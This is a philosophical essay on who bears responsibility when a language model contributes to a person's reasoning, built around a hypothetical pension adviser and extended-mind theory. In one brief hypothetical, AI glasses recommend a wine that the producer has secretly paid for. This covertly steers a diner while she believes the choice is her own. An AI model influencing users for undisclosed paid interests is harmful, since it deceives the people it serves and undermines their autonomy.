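# Who Is Responsible When an AI Model Is Part of a Person's Own Reasoning

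## The question and the ideas it rests on

When a person reasons with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and the result harms someone, the blame may fall on the person, the company that built the model, whoever deployed it, or nobody. The question belongs to both ethics and the philosophy of mind, because some philosophers hold that a device people think with can literally be part of their thinking. If a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to questions) can be such a part, then its mistakes may be its user's own mistakes. The company that trained it would also have built part of the user's mind, and could change that part remotely.

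### The pension case

Suppose a client wants to move his retirement savings, and his financial adviser uses a language model to choose between two possible transfers. One of them triggers an exit charge, a fee that the old pension provider deducts when the money leaves. The model omits the charge from its comparison and recommends that transfer. The client ends up £12,000 worse off.

The case has three versions. In the *worked through* version, the adviser and the model reason together over forty turns. She questions its assumptions, it revises its answers, and she redoes the figures herself. Her sums come out right because the figures she checks leave out the charge. In the *accepted* version, she asks one question and pastes the answer into her recommendation without reading it. In the *delegated* version, she uses an AI agent, meaning a model with tools and permissions that plans and carries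 out many steps towards a goal. The agent has access to her accounts and files the transfer while she sleeps.

Education researchers draw a contrast much like the one between working through and accepting. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* cites a randomised study in which students with ChatGPT wrote essays of similar quality to those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to monitor and regulate their own work. It also cites studies in which feedback over many turns brought small to medium gains in higher-order thinking. The participants were students and no client's savings were at stake, so the findings show only that the two ways of working can differ in how the user thinks.

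The case involves three parties besides the client. The adviser is the user. The developer is the company that trains the model and can change it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model into service for particular users. Here that is the adviser's firm, which bought access, wrote the model's standing instructions and decided which client records it could open. One company can be both developer and deployer.

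If the client complains and the adviser says that she used a faulty tool, we look at the tool's maker and at the care she took. In *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, Heersmink (2016) discusses Apple's 2012 navigation program, which sent drivers heading for an Alaskan airport onto a taxiway and drivers heading for the Australian town of Mildura into a national park. He would hold the designers responsible, and to some degree any driver who followed such directions without a little scepticism, but never the program. He also imagines a ship that hits a rock because an alidade, an instrument for taking sightings, gave a wrong reading. If a sailor forgot to calibrate it, the crew may share the responsibility. If the instrument malfunctioned, Heersmink would not blame the sailor, the navigator or the captain. So a user who handled her tool properly and could not have spotted the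 defect has a good excuse.

"She took bad advice" divides the responsibility differently, because it involves a second mind. A colleague who left out the exit charge could have remembered it, can explain why she didn't, and can take a share of the blame. The adviser is responsible for having trusted the colleague, which may have been perfectly reasonable. If a model takes the colleague's place, it is not obvious who should take the colleague's share of the blame. Heersmink argues that artefacts cannot be responsible, because they have no intentions and punishment means nothing to them.

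Now suppose the adviser had made the comparison in her head and forgotten the charge. Nobody would look for a manufacturer or a colleague to blame, but people do blame one another for forgetting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of a babysitter who forgets an infant's dietary restrictions and feeds her something she is allergic to. Without some excuse, the babysitter seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking of the restrictions at the time. If the model was part of the adviser's own reasoning, its omission looks like a lapse of this kind, and it is harder for her to plead a hidden defect because the defect was in her. She might still have an excuse, as does someone who miscalculates because of an undetected stroke.

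### Otto's notebook

The third description draws on the extended-mind thesis, or extended cognition, the view that things outside the head can be literal parts of a person's thinking. Its best-known statement, *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. Turning the shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be thinking. They find no difference between the implant and the button except location, and whether location matters is the question in dispute.

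The general rule they draw from this is now called the parity principle. Under this rule, if something outside the head does a job that people would unhesitatingly count as part of thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of thinking. Some later theorists find the rule too narrow, because outside resources often do things that no brain does. In their 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Newen and Gallagher give the example of a phone app that lets someone converse with a Japanese colleague without knowing Japanese. Language models can fit either view, since an adviser might use one for a calculation she could do herself or to attempt an analysis she could not otherwise do.

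Clark and Chalmers move from thinking to belief with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, finds the address, 53rd Street, in his notebook and goes there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, hears of the same exhibition, recalls the address and goes too. Inga evidently believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it as well, because the notebook entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. Saying that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook would add an extra step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody adds such a step about Inga's memory. The possibility that someone might take the notebook away doesn't distinguish the two cases either,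 since a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain.

Four features make Otto's case persuasive to Clark and Chalmers. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he accepts what he finds there automatically, and he consciously accepted it once before, when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether this earlier acceptance is necessary, which matters here because a person has not previously accepted a model's fresh answer to a new question. Automatic acceptance, oddly, fits the adviser who pastes in the answer unread better than the one who argues with the model for forty turns. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several counts, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. Philosophers have since proposed other tests of how closely a person and a device are joined.

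A variation on the Otto example, in which his twin has written down "51st Street" by mistake, shows how the thesis would affect blame. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the twin believes that the museum is on 51st Street, so the written mistake is his own false belief. By the same reasoning, the missing exit charge would be a gap in what the adviser herself believed. But the twin made the mistake himself, while the adviser's gap came from a model that other people built. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, but they offer no general answer. They also suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Heersmink accepts this for Otto: if the notebook is part of his cognitive system, altering it is the same as altering information in his biological memory. A developer that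 replaces one version of a model with another might then be altering part of a user's cognitive system.

The thesis can also apply more widely than its supporters may want. Clark and Chalmers allow that some of a person's beliefs might reside in his secretary or accountant. The client's beliefs about his pension might then reside partly in his adviser, but it would be strange to blame the client for the exit charge for that reason.

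### Part of the thinking, or an influence on it

The main rival to the extended view is embedded cognition, the view that outside things influence thinking, even strongly, without being part of it. Newen and Gallagher explain the difference with a car. A motor is part of what makes something a car. Fuel makes the car go, but a car with an empty tank is still a car. The two views disagree about whether Otto's notebook is like the motor, as the extended view holds, or like the fuel.

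Robert Rupert defends the embedded view in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He accepts that people rely on their surroundings far more than psychologists once supposed. A man who wants to speak to his friend, the only other living thing in the room, can quickly scan for signs of life instead of comparing everything he sees with a detailed memory of her face. The room simplifies the problem his brain must solve without becoming part of his mind. Rupert adds that one thing is not part of another just because we need to know about the first to understand the second. A historian cannot fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if the embedded view explains the same findings, we should prefer it by default because it requires a smaller change in what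 scientists already believe.

Defenders of extension have replied by rejecting the sharp line between causes of thinking and parts of it. They say that when a person and a device influence each other closely enough, the thinking consists of that coupling. Newen and Gallagher don't expect the dispute to be settled until the two sides agree on some of the central concepts.

The two camps can agree on every event in the pension case and still disagree about where the error happened. On the embedded view, the model fed a bad input into the adviser's thinking, while on the extended view her thinking itself went wrong. It would be hasty to infer blame from either description. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) separate the question of whether a device is part of someone's cognition from the connected question of whether it is part of the agent, the one who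 acts and whom others can hold responsible. They say the second question depends on whether the person is in control or something is manipulating her.

Telakivi and colleagues write about extenders, which are external devices or programs coupled to a person so that they support or add to her thinking. She loses the added ability when she loses the extender. They take their notation from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in which A[E] stands for a person A and an extender E treated as one thinker, while A+E stands for two collaborators. "She took bad advice" describes the adviser and her model as A+E, and "it was part of her own reasoning" describes them as A[E]. Telakivi and colleagues place AI extenders in a murky region between using a tool and working with a partner. They also reserve the word "extender" for devices that are not autonomous, which makes it harder to apply the word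 to the AI agent in the delegated version.

### What "responsible" can mean

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Someone who asks it may only want to know the causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but she may be blameless. We can likewise list the many causes of the client's loss without blaming anyone. They include the model's omission, how the developer trained the model, the firm's decision to buy it, the adviser's recommendation and the old provider's fee.

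A person is blameworthy when it is fitting to blame them for a fault. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in 1962 that people resent an injury far more when it comes from contempt or indifference than when it is an accident. The client may likewise resent an adviser who never looked at the figures more than one who redid them, although he has lost £12,000 either way.

Answerability is owing others an explanation and a response for what happened, whether or not one was at fault. It is a relation between people, as in Gary Watson's remark that a person is responsible "to others for something", the starting point of *Holding others responsible*. The adviser owes her client an account of how the charge went missing even if no competent adviser would have caught it. Philosophers use the word in different ways. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, for example,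 treats answerability as one of three distinct kinds of responsibility and ties it to a person's judgments about what is worth doing.

Liability means being legally required to pay compensation or face punishment. A firm can owe a client money even when nobody there did anything wrong, and a person can behave badly without breaking any law. So in the worked-through version, it is at least coherent to say that the adviser is blameless but must still explain herself, and that her firm must pay.

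### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame and treat meeting both as sufficient. The control condition requires that a person could guide what she did by reasons. In an influential version by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the process that produced the action must respond to reasons and must also be the person's own. The ownership requirement is awkward to apply to the adviser, because the process that produced her recommendation ran partly through a model that she did not make and cannot inspect.

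The knowledge condition requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But he may lose it if he caused his own ignorance, for instance by throwing away the instruction booklet unread when the gym hired him. Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions, though some count knowledge as a component of control, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

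The adviser who accepts the answer unread is much like John with his booklet, but the answer left the charge out, so reading it might not have alerted her to it. Whether she should have known then depends on whether a competent adviser would have noticed the omission. The same standard applies to the adviser who worked through the comparison, though she made much more effort. The adviser who delegated was asleep when the transfer went in, so any control she had came from her earlier decision to give the AI agent access and the limits she set on it.

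A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems warranted but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Heersmink's case of the ship with the malfunctioning alidade is not necessarily one, since people may accept a pure accident without wanting to blame anyone. The client who wakes to find £12,000 gone after a transfer that no human reviewed is less likely to see the loss as an accident.

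## When a model counts as part of a person's thinking

The missing exit charge was a lapse in the adviser's own reasoning only if the model was part of that reasoning, which depends on how she and the model are connected. Clark and Chalmers based their account of this connection on four features of Otto's reliance on his notebook: constant use, easy access, automatic endorsement (acceptance without checking) and past endorsement. Their account was looser than the checklist many later writers have made of it. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out, Clark and Chalmers allowed that something can be partly in someone's mind, that there may be no definite answer, and that the answer can depend on the conversation in which the question comes up. A regulator and a psychologist might give different answers about the same adviser without either being wrong.

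### The four conditions applied to a model

Whether use is constant depends more on the user than on the model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures from late 2025, in which 21% of US workers said they did at least some of their work with AI and 31% of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. That is frequent, but less constant than Otto's use of his notebook. If someone often answers questions without opening her Filofax (a paper organiser), Clark and Chalmers think its contents count less clearly as her beliefs. An adviser who checks every pension transfer with the model comes close to Otto, while one who used it only for this client is more like someone looking something up in a library book. The condition can also hold for one subject and not others, so the model might be part of her thinking about transfers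 but not about mortgages.

A model answers in seconds, but easy access also depends on whether a person can reliably get the fact she needs from it. Outages don't matter much, since Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. But Otto's notebook gives him the same address every time, whereas a model may answer the same question differently each time. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a slow connection to the rest of her mind. They say she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can retrieve the address, but they would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for it, with mixed results. Suppose that the adviser's model mentions the exit charge only when she words the question in a particular way. She then has poor access to the fact she needs, even though she can easily use the model.

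Endorsement means taking up a model's contribution as one's own belief, reason or decision. Otto does this automatically with what is in his notebook, without checking it against a map. Margondai and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a language model this way, and they cite 2024 research in which models mostly reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not their answers were right. A person who uses a model well will check it, so on a strict reading of the conditions the model is "consulted, not extended". The adviser who argued with the model for forty turns therefore fails the condition, and her close engagement with the model counts against treating it as part of her thinking.

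Under the strict reading, a model has to meet a higher standard than anyone applies to memory. Inga relies on her memory by default, but if she had gone to the wrong address twice that month, she would look this one up, and her memory would still be hers. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), which is about the memory of AI agents rather than people, locates endorsement in the loop that consults a store, not in the store itself. By the same reasoning, whether a user automatically endorses a model's answers depends on how she has arranged her work, so it can't be determined from the model alone.

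Andy Clark's 2025 proposal fits this looser reading. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle be part of a person's thinking, and that people therefore need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical practices that keep delegated thinking from degrading their own. An adviser with good hygiene might learn that her model gets tax bands right but tends to leave out fees. She would then accept the tax figures and check the fees every time, much as someone with a poor memory for names checks names. The adviser in the worked-through version did have critical habits, but she applied them to the arithmetic, which was correct, and not to what the comparison had left out.

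Past endorsement is the hardest condition for a model to meet, because the adviser can't have already accepted a comparison that didn't exist until she asked for it. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about this condition, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask whether a reader believes what is on the page in front of her before she reads it, and they leave that question open. Without the condition, we might have to say that the adviser in the accepted version believed every sentence of a page she passed on without reading, which would be odd.

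The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes two parts of the argument for extension. The first is about processing, and it implies that a calculator someone keeps clipped to her and consistently uses may do some of her thinking. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is about particular beliefs, such as Otto's belief about the museum. Past endorsement matters for beliefs but makes little sense as a requirement for processing. Nobody accepts the product of 3,567 and 5,674 before working it out, and a calculator would be useless if they had to. The model's fresh answer resembles the calculator's. So it is more plausible that the adviser's reasoning contained a faulty step than that she already held a false belief about the exit charge. If the model also keeps notes on her clients that she wrote or approved, those notes are much more like Otto's notebook and could meet all four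 conditions.

### Degrees of integration

Several of these difficulties come from requiring a yes-or-no answer. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, replaces the test with eight dimensions, each a matter of degree. The dimensions describe the relation between a person and an artefact, so the same compass can be closely integrated with a sailor's thinking and hardly at all with a tourist's.

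- **Information flow** can run one way, as from a road sign to a driver, or both ways, as when someone writes a shopping list and later reads it. It is reciprocal when each step depends on the one before, as in writing a paper, where an outline prompts details and the details change the outline.
- **Reliability** concerns access to the artefact, including how much the person depends on it.
- **Durability** runs from a single use to a permanent relationship like Otto's.
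- **Trust** means taking the information to be true, either implicitly or after a conscious check.
- **Procedural transparency** is the ease of using the artefact without attending to how, as a practised user handles an abacus.
- **Informational transparency** is the ease of understanding what it shows. Most people can read a photograph, but a brain scan takes training.
- **Individualisation** means fitting the artefact to its user, as a scholar does by underlining and annotating a book.
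- **Transformation** covers changes in either of them, as when someone has navigated a city with a map for so long that she no longer needs it.

A pair that scores high on everything is clearly a case of extended cognition, and one that scores low on everything is clearly a case of embedded cognition. Heersmink sees a large grey area between them and sets no threshold.

To apply this to the pension case, suppose the adviser has used the firm's model every working day for a year in both versions, so the versions differ only in what she did for this client. The ratings are rough judgments.

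| Dimension | Worked through | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | High: forty turns, each building on the last | Low: one question and one answer |
| Reliability | High: always available at work | High: the same |
| Durability | High: daily use, long session | Medium: daily use, brief contact |
| Trust | Medium: explicit, after checking | High: implicit, without reading |
| Procedural transparency | Medium: she thinks about how to question it | High: she asks and pastes |
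| Informational transparency | High: she follows the comparison | Unclear: she could follow it but doesn't read it |
| Individualisation | Medium: the exchange fills up with her own questions and corrections | Low: a standard answer |
| Transformation | Medium: she picks up its way of comparing transfers | Low: she learns nothing from it |

The worked-through version is ahead on most rows, but the accepted version is ahead on trust and procedural transparency. Robert Clowes, another philosopher of extended cognition, has suggested that those two matter most, at least when an artefact serves as memory. On that weighting, the adviser who read nothing is more closely integrated with her model than the other adviser is with hers. Heersmink won't prioritize any dimension, because doing so encourages us to overlook the others. He offers the scheme as a toolbox for describing cases, and it works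 well for that, but without weights we can't use it to determine which adviser's thinking the model was more a part of.

Transparency is also a doubtful guide because smooth use may only mean that the user hasn't noticed what the tool is contributing. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) discusses a smart racket that anticipates a tennis player's strokes and changes them in ways she isn't fully aware of, while she feels an uninterrupted flow. That feeling is a weaker sign that the tool is serving her purposes than smooth use of a notebook would be. The adviser who asks the model and pastes its answer may find her work just as smooth.

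In a 2018 commentary on Heersmink, Witold Wachowski objects that it isn't always possible to grade integration. In a ship's navigation team, for example, the people and the instruments are all components, with no one person at the centre. Some of them work together only briefly, and asking how integrated one navigator is with one instrument may be meaningless. Wachowski would treat the team as a mechanism, a set of organised parts whose interaction does a job. His objection applies to complex systems, not to Otto. An adviser with a chat window looks simple enough to grade, but her firm's whole arrangement may not be, since the firm's standing instructions and its choice of client records also shaped the comparison.

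Direct measurement has problems too. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that AI should count as a working part of an individual's cognition. It suggests tracking the mutual information between a person's decisions and the model's, meaning how well one predicts the other. An adviser who pasted in every answer would get the highest possible score, but she would also be a clear example of what the paper warns against as "cognitive surrender", the unreflective handing over of judgment to automated systems. The paper also suggests measuring how far a person's conclusions diverge from the model's suggestions. That measure would not distinguish her from a careful adviser who checked every answer and found it right, because neither adviser's conclusions would diverge at all.

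### Extended, assisted or replaced

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines an extender as something that is coupled to a person and whose removal takes away at least the whole of its benefit. The loss is greater than the benefit in cases of atrophy, where someone has relied on a device for so long that she does worse without it than she did before she had it. A drug that improves concentration is not an extender, because it works inside the brain. A newly learned rule of thumb is not one either, because it stays with the person.

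Their notation covers two relations besides A+E (two collaborators) and A[E] (one extended thinker). In A←E, the system replaces the person at the task. In AE, the person has internalised what the system does and no longer needs it.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold illustrate the differences with translation. If someone gives a program a whole novel and takes back the result, the program has done the task in her place. If she studies the result and picks up elegant ways of translating, she has internalised part of what the program does. If she regularly uses an interactive version, she might instead give it the easy passages, keep the ones she expects it to get wrong, and correct sentences that make no sense. Even if she knows only a little of the languages, she and the program can then translate much better than either could alone. They call this extension rather than collaboration because the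 program lacks autonomy.

The accepted version of the pension case is like the novel. The adviser handed over the comparison and took back a result, so the model replaced her at that task. The worked-through version is closer to the interactive translator, since she questioned the output and did some of the work herself, though one could also describe it as two parties working together. After forty turns, she may also have internalised the model's method of comparing transfers, including its omission. If she leaves out an exit charge next month without using the model, the mistake is in her own head under any theory.

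The loss test doesn't by itself separate extension from ordinary help, because the adviser would also lose something if a good colleague resigned. The distinction therefore depends mostly on the word "coupled" in the definition, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the line is sometimes blurry. They even allow that a parent can extend a child.

It is also unclear how much ability a person would have to lose without a model for it to count as part of her thinking. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine an Inga who remembers the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They see no good reason to deny that the notebook is part of her thinking, provided that she relies on what she reads there. Likewise, someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still think with pen and paper. The adviser who worked through the model's analysis could probably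 have compared the transfers without help, but on this view that doesn't count against the model being part of her thinking. It would not have been part of her thinking if she had asked for its analysis and then ignored it.

Smart and his co-authors used this example to ask whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. They had built Digital Andy, an OpenAI model connected to a searchable store of 58 of Andy Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. Smart and his co-authors concluded that the store is not to the model what the notebook is to Otto, mainly because the app does the searching and the model only receives the results, whereas Otto decides for himself to open his notebook. The three disagree about how much this difference matters, and they note that it doesn't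 rule out newer models that choose when to search.

Their reasoning is also relevant to the adviser, because it suggests asking who is at the centre of the system. In both versions she opens the model, asks the question and decides when to stop. Clark has held that the human organism remains the core of extended thinking and is currently its most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* sets out this view and then challenges it, proposing that people could instead extend the cognition of machines. That proposal fits the accepted version uncomfortably well, because the model did the comparing and the adviser moved the text from one window to another.

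### Does coupling make something a part?

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that arguments for extension often commit what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a person's thinking because it is causally coupled to that thinking. The adviser's coffee affects her concentration, and her concentration affects how fast she drinks it, but the coffee is not part of her reasoning.

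Clark replied in 2008, in a passage that Heersmink quotes, that coupling makes an object part of a person's cognitive routines by giving it a role in them, not by making the object itself cognitive. Otto's notebook has such a role, though it has no beliefs of its own. The coffee doesn't, because the adviser's reasoning uses no information from it. Supporters of extension disagree about what the right role is. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, some look to the function a technology performs and others to how people physically handle it. A language model fits the functional account better, because a chat involves little physical handling beyond typing.

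Clark's reply doesn't say what makes a routine cognitive. Adams and Aizawa answer that thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't come from other people's conventions. A model's output would probably fail that test. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that models can take part in human thinking, but they agree that the purposes in a model's output come from people. They compare the output to road signs. A stop sign directs traffic without understanding English, and if an AI system learned to design new signs from traffic data, the purposes behind those signs would still be human. But the words in Otto's notebook also get their meaning from convention, so the test excludes the notebook too. Someone who accepts Otto's case therefore can't consistently use the test against the adviser's.

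*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that an AI system becomes part of a user's cognition when the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the user's own faculties, and the two are causally coupled. It tries to shift the burden of proof to critics by arguing that they must either reject functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does, or name a missing ingredient that researchers could test for. Adams and Aizawa name an ingredient, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would detect it. Testing the paper's own predictions would also require long-term studies of users, and the paper accepts that its theory fails if those studies contradict it.

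Another objection, known as cognitive bloat, is that if coupling is enough, a person's mind might spread to her phone, her bookshelves and most of the internet. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* replies that only reliable and persistent couplings count, and that Clark and Chalmers's conditions, now often called "glue and trust", pick these out. This reply works better for a website that someone opens once than for a popular language model, which can be reliably available to millions of people who trust it. The same omission might then be a lapse in all of their minds. Heersmink partly answers this by arguing that an artefact has cognitive status only while someone is using it. On this view, only the model's work in the adviser's own exchange would belong to her thinking, not the whole model. Thousands of advisers could still make the same mistake on the same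 day, each in her own reasoning.

Robert Rupert's embedded view avoids both objections because it treats the model as a strong influence on thinking that stays in the adviser's head. The view is most convincing for brief encounters. Clark and Chalmers could call the notebook a needless extra step in explaining what Otto does because he relies on it for nearly everything. For an adviser who has used a model once, "she asked it, and she believed the answer" is a complete explanation. If she has run every case through it for a year, calling the model part of her mind begins to be useful. This argument depends on her long-term habits, so it doesn't settle whether the worked-through or the accepted version is the better candidate.

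### When the model writes part of the thought

Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, whereas a language model adds content of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo therefore think that generative AI needs its own category. It doesn't fit theories of extended cognition, which assume that the purposeful contributions come from the human, or theories of social cognition, which assume a second person who understands what is going on.

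Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo begin with a conversation about the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. You want to criticize his writing but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", you repeat it, and the opinion you have expressed is your own. When an AI system supplies the word instead, they call it midtended cognition, which they place between intention and extension. They define midtention as occurring when a person is producing something with a generative system, the system's interventions become part of the person's intentional production of it, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it. Barandiaran and Almendros had earlier introduced the adjective "midtentional" in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024).

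In the pension case, the adviser might type "I recommend the second transfer because" and keep the model's suggested ending, "its annual costs are lower". Perhaps she was about to write those words, or would have reached the same conclusion after some research. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that people also adopt suggestions out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. Some of these motives seem to make the reason much more her own than others do, but the definition requires only that she keep some sense of authorship.

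That sense can mislead. In another of their examples, a diner is unsure which wine to order, and a pair of AI glasses whispers the name of one that suits her taste and her meal. The wine's producer has paid for the recommendation. The diner might have chosen the same wine if she had noticed it on the list, but she might equally have chosen one of two others. She can't know which she would have chosen just from feeling that the choice was her own.

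Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also replace Heersmink's eight dimensions with two of their own, width and depth. Width is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interleave. At the shallow end, they exchange finished products or whole sentences and paragraphs, which counts as conversation. Midtention begins deeper, at the level of single words or notes, and continues down to small movements that people are barely aware of. Devices connected to the brain would be deeper still.

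By this measure, most chatbot use is conversation, including all forty turns of the worked-through version. Clark and Chalmers use a broader standard, counting people brainstorming around a table as a system coupled by language. The forty turns also fit Heersmink's reciprocal flow, because each message depended on the ones before it. The disagreement is partly over whether fine interleaving matters more than mutual dependence. Fine interleaving alone seems a poor sign that the thinking is the adviser's own. If she accepted suggestions word by word, she could easily contribute less than she did by arguing over whole paragraphs. She would also have less chance to object, because a suggested word can become part of her sentence before she has considered it, whereas she can read a complete message and question it.

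## Who can bear the blame: the person, the pair or the model

Suppose the model really was part of the adviser's thinking when it left out the exit charge. A short argument then leads from there to blame:

1. A person is responsible for errors in her own reasoning.
2. The model's omission was an error in the adviser's own reasoning.
3. So the adviser is responsible for the model's omission.

The conclusion follows if "responsible" means the same thing throughout. If it means answerable, premise 1 is easy to accept, but the conclusion is modest, because the adviser would owe her client an explanation whether she had used a model, a colleague or a calculator. The argument matters more if "responsible" means blameworthy, but then premise 1 is false as stated.

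### Errors inside the head

Few people would blame a person for a miscalculation caused by an undetected stroke, even though it happened in her own brain. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes a similar point about a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The movement comes from the person's own brain, but it doesn't express anything the person was committed to doing. So a hidden defect can excuse the adviser whether it was in her tool or in her brain.

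Forgetting is different, because people do blame the forgetful babysitter. A stroke breaks something that was working, whereas a healthy memory loses things all the time, and adults know this and write lists. Language models also leave things out when nothing has broken. So omitting the exit charge looks more like forgetting than like a stroke, at least for a user who has had time to learn what her model tends to miss. But the adviser has had decades to learn about her memory and only a year to learn about the model.

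Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into movement or speech, test premise 1 harder because the device is closely tied to the brain and makes errors of its own. Miller, in *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, considers an interface that carries out a plan as if it were a command. For example, a man who moves a robotic arm through an implant might intend to smash his neighbour's window tomorrow, but the arm smashes it today. He formed the plan voluntarily, but he might have changed his mind overnight. Miller treats this as a problem of moral luck, in which a person's responsibility depends partly on things beyond his control, and suggests that such users may deserve punishment. Much of the reason to blame the man is his bad intention. The adviser never intended to hide a charge from her client, so his example gives little reason to blame her.

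Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that it is confused to demand to know whether an implant read its user's intention correctly before we judge him. When judging culpability, he would treat action through an interface like action with an ordinary tool, even if a complex one. The man with the robotic arm would then resemble someone who plans to shoot a rival tomorrow and whose rifle goes off today while he is cleaning it. We would ask what he knew about the rifle and how carefully he handled it. If Rathkopf is right, putting a device inside someone's skull doesn't change the standard by which we judge her use of it, and calling an outside device part of her mind probably doesn't either.

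An action isn't someone's own just because the result matches what they intended. If the software in a brain-controlled wheelchair makes an error, takes over the steering, and happens to go exactly where the user wanted, the user still didn't drive there.

Speech implants are closer to the adviser's situation, because some of them contain language models. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) discusses devices under development for people who cannot speak, such as patients with locked-in syndrome. The patient vividly imagines saying something, and the device decodes the brain activity and synthesises the words. A statistical language model helps with the decoding, so both the patient and the model influence the words produced.

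Suppose the device turns a mild complaint into an insult. We might try to hold the patient responsible by tracing the insult back to an earlier moment when he did have control, such as when he switched the device on. In a chapter of *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024), edited by Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich, Stephen Rainey argues that tracing can give a rough account of responsibility for the effects of such speech, but not for its content. The same distinction applies to the adviser. Her decision to rely on a model might make her responsible for the client's loss, but the model's omission still isn't a judgment she made.

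Marco Stier, in another chapter of the collection by Heinrichs and colleagues, applies the extended-mind thesis to doctors who use AI to help decide on treatment. A doctor can refuse to use such a system and perhaps give patients worse care, or use it and make it very hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Stier tries treating the doctor and the system as one coupled thinker, and concludes that a responsibility gap remains. This may be because, if the doctor had no way of knowing that the system had misread a scan, counting the system as part of her mind doesn't give her one.

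Premise 1 therefore needs an exception for cases where a person lacked the control or knowledge that blame for errors in her own reasoning requires. With that exception, we can't use the argument to judge the adviser until we know what she could control and should have known. We would have to ask the same questions if the model were only a tool. The extended view may still change what we presume at the start, because we tend to presume that someone who forgets something important was at fault until she offers an excuse.

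### Blaming the pair

If the adviser and the model did the thinking together, the blame might belong to them as a unit. In *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, Hanson (2008) defended such a view, treating moral responsibility as a type of causal responsibility and assigning it to "extended agencies", combinations of people and things. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) replied that an object doesn't become morally responsible just because an outcome couldn't have happened without it.

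Hanson (2009) tried again in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, this time making clear that he didn't think objects were responsible by themselves. He begins with the principle that responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, he says, the student, the database and the software carry out the search together, because it takes all of them. He then imagines a murder in which one person provokes the victim into chasing him into the street and an accomplice runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that responsibility requires awareness and freedom, and that only the two people have these. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for running someone down unless it happens, and it couldn't have happened without the car, so the responsibility lies with the whole combination, including the car. He makes the same argument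 about two people who use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well.

The fact that the act needed the car is a weak reason to include the car in the responsible party. Nobody can be blamed for a killing unless the victim dies, but it doesn't follow that everything that contributed to the death shares the blame. Hanson admits in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the petrol, the weather and the state of the road also belonged to the extended agency. He leaves such things out when they are too minor or too constant to matter. That is sensible, but it makes the boundary of the responsible party depend on what we find worth mentioning.

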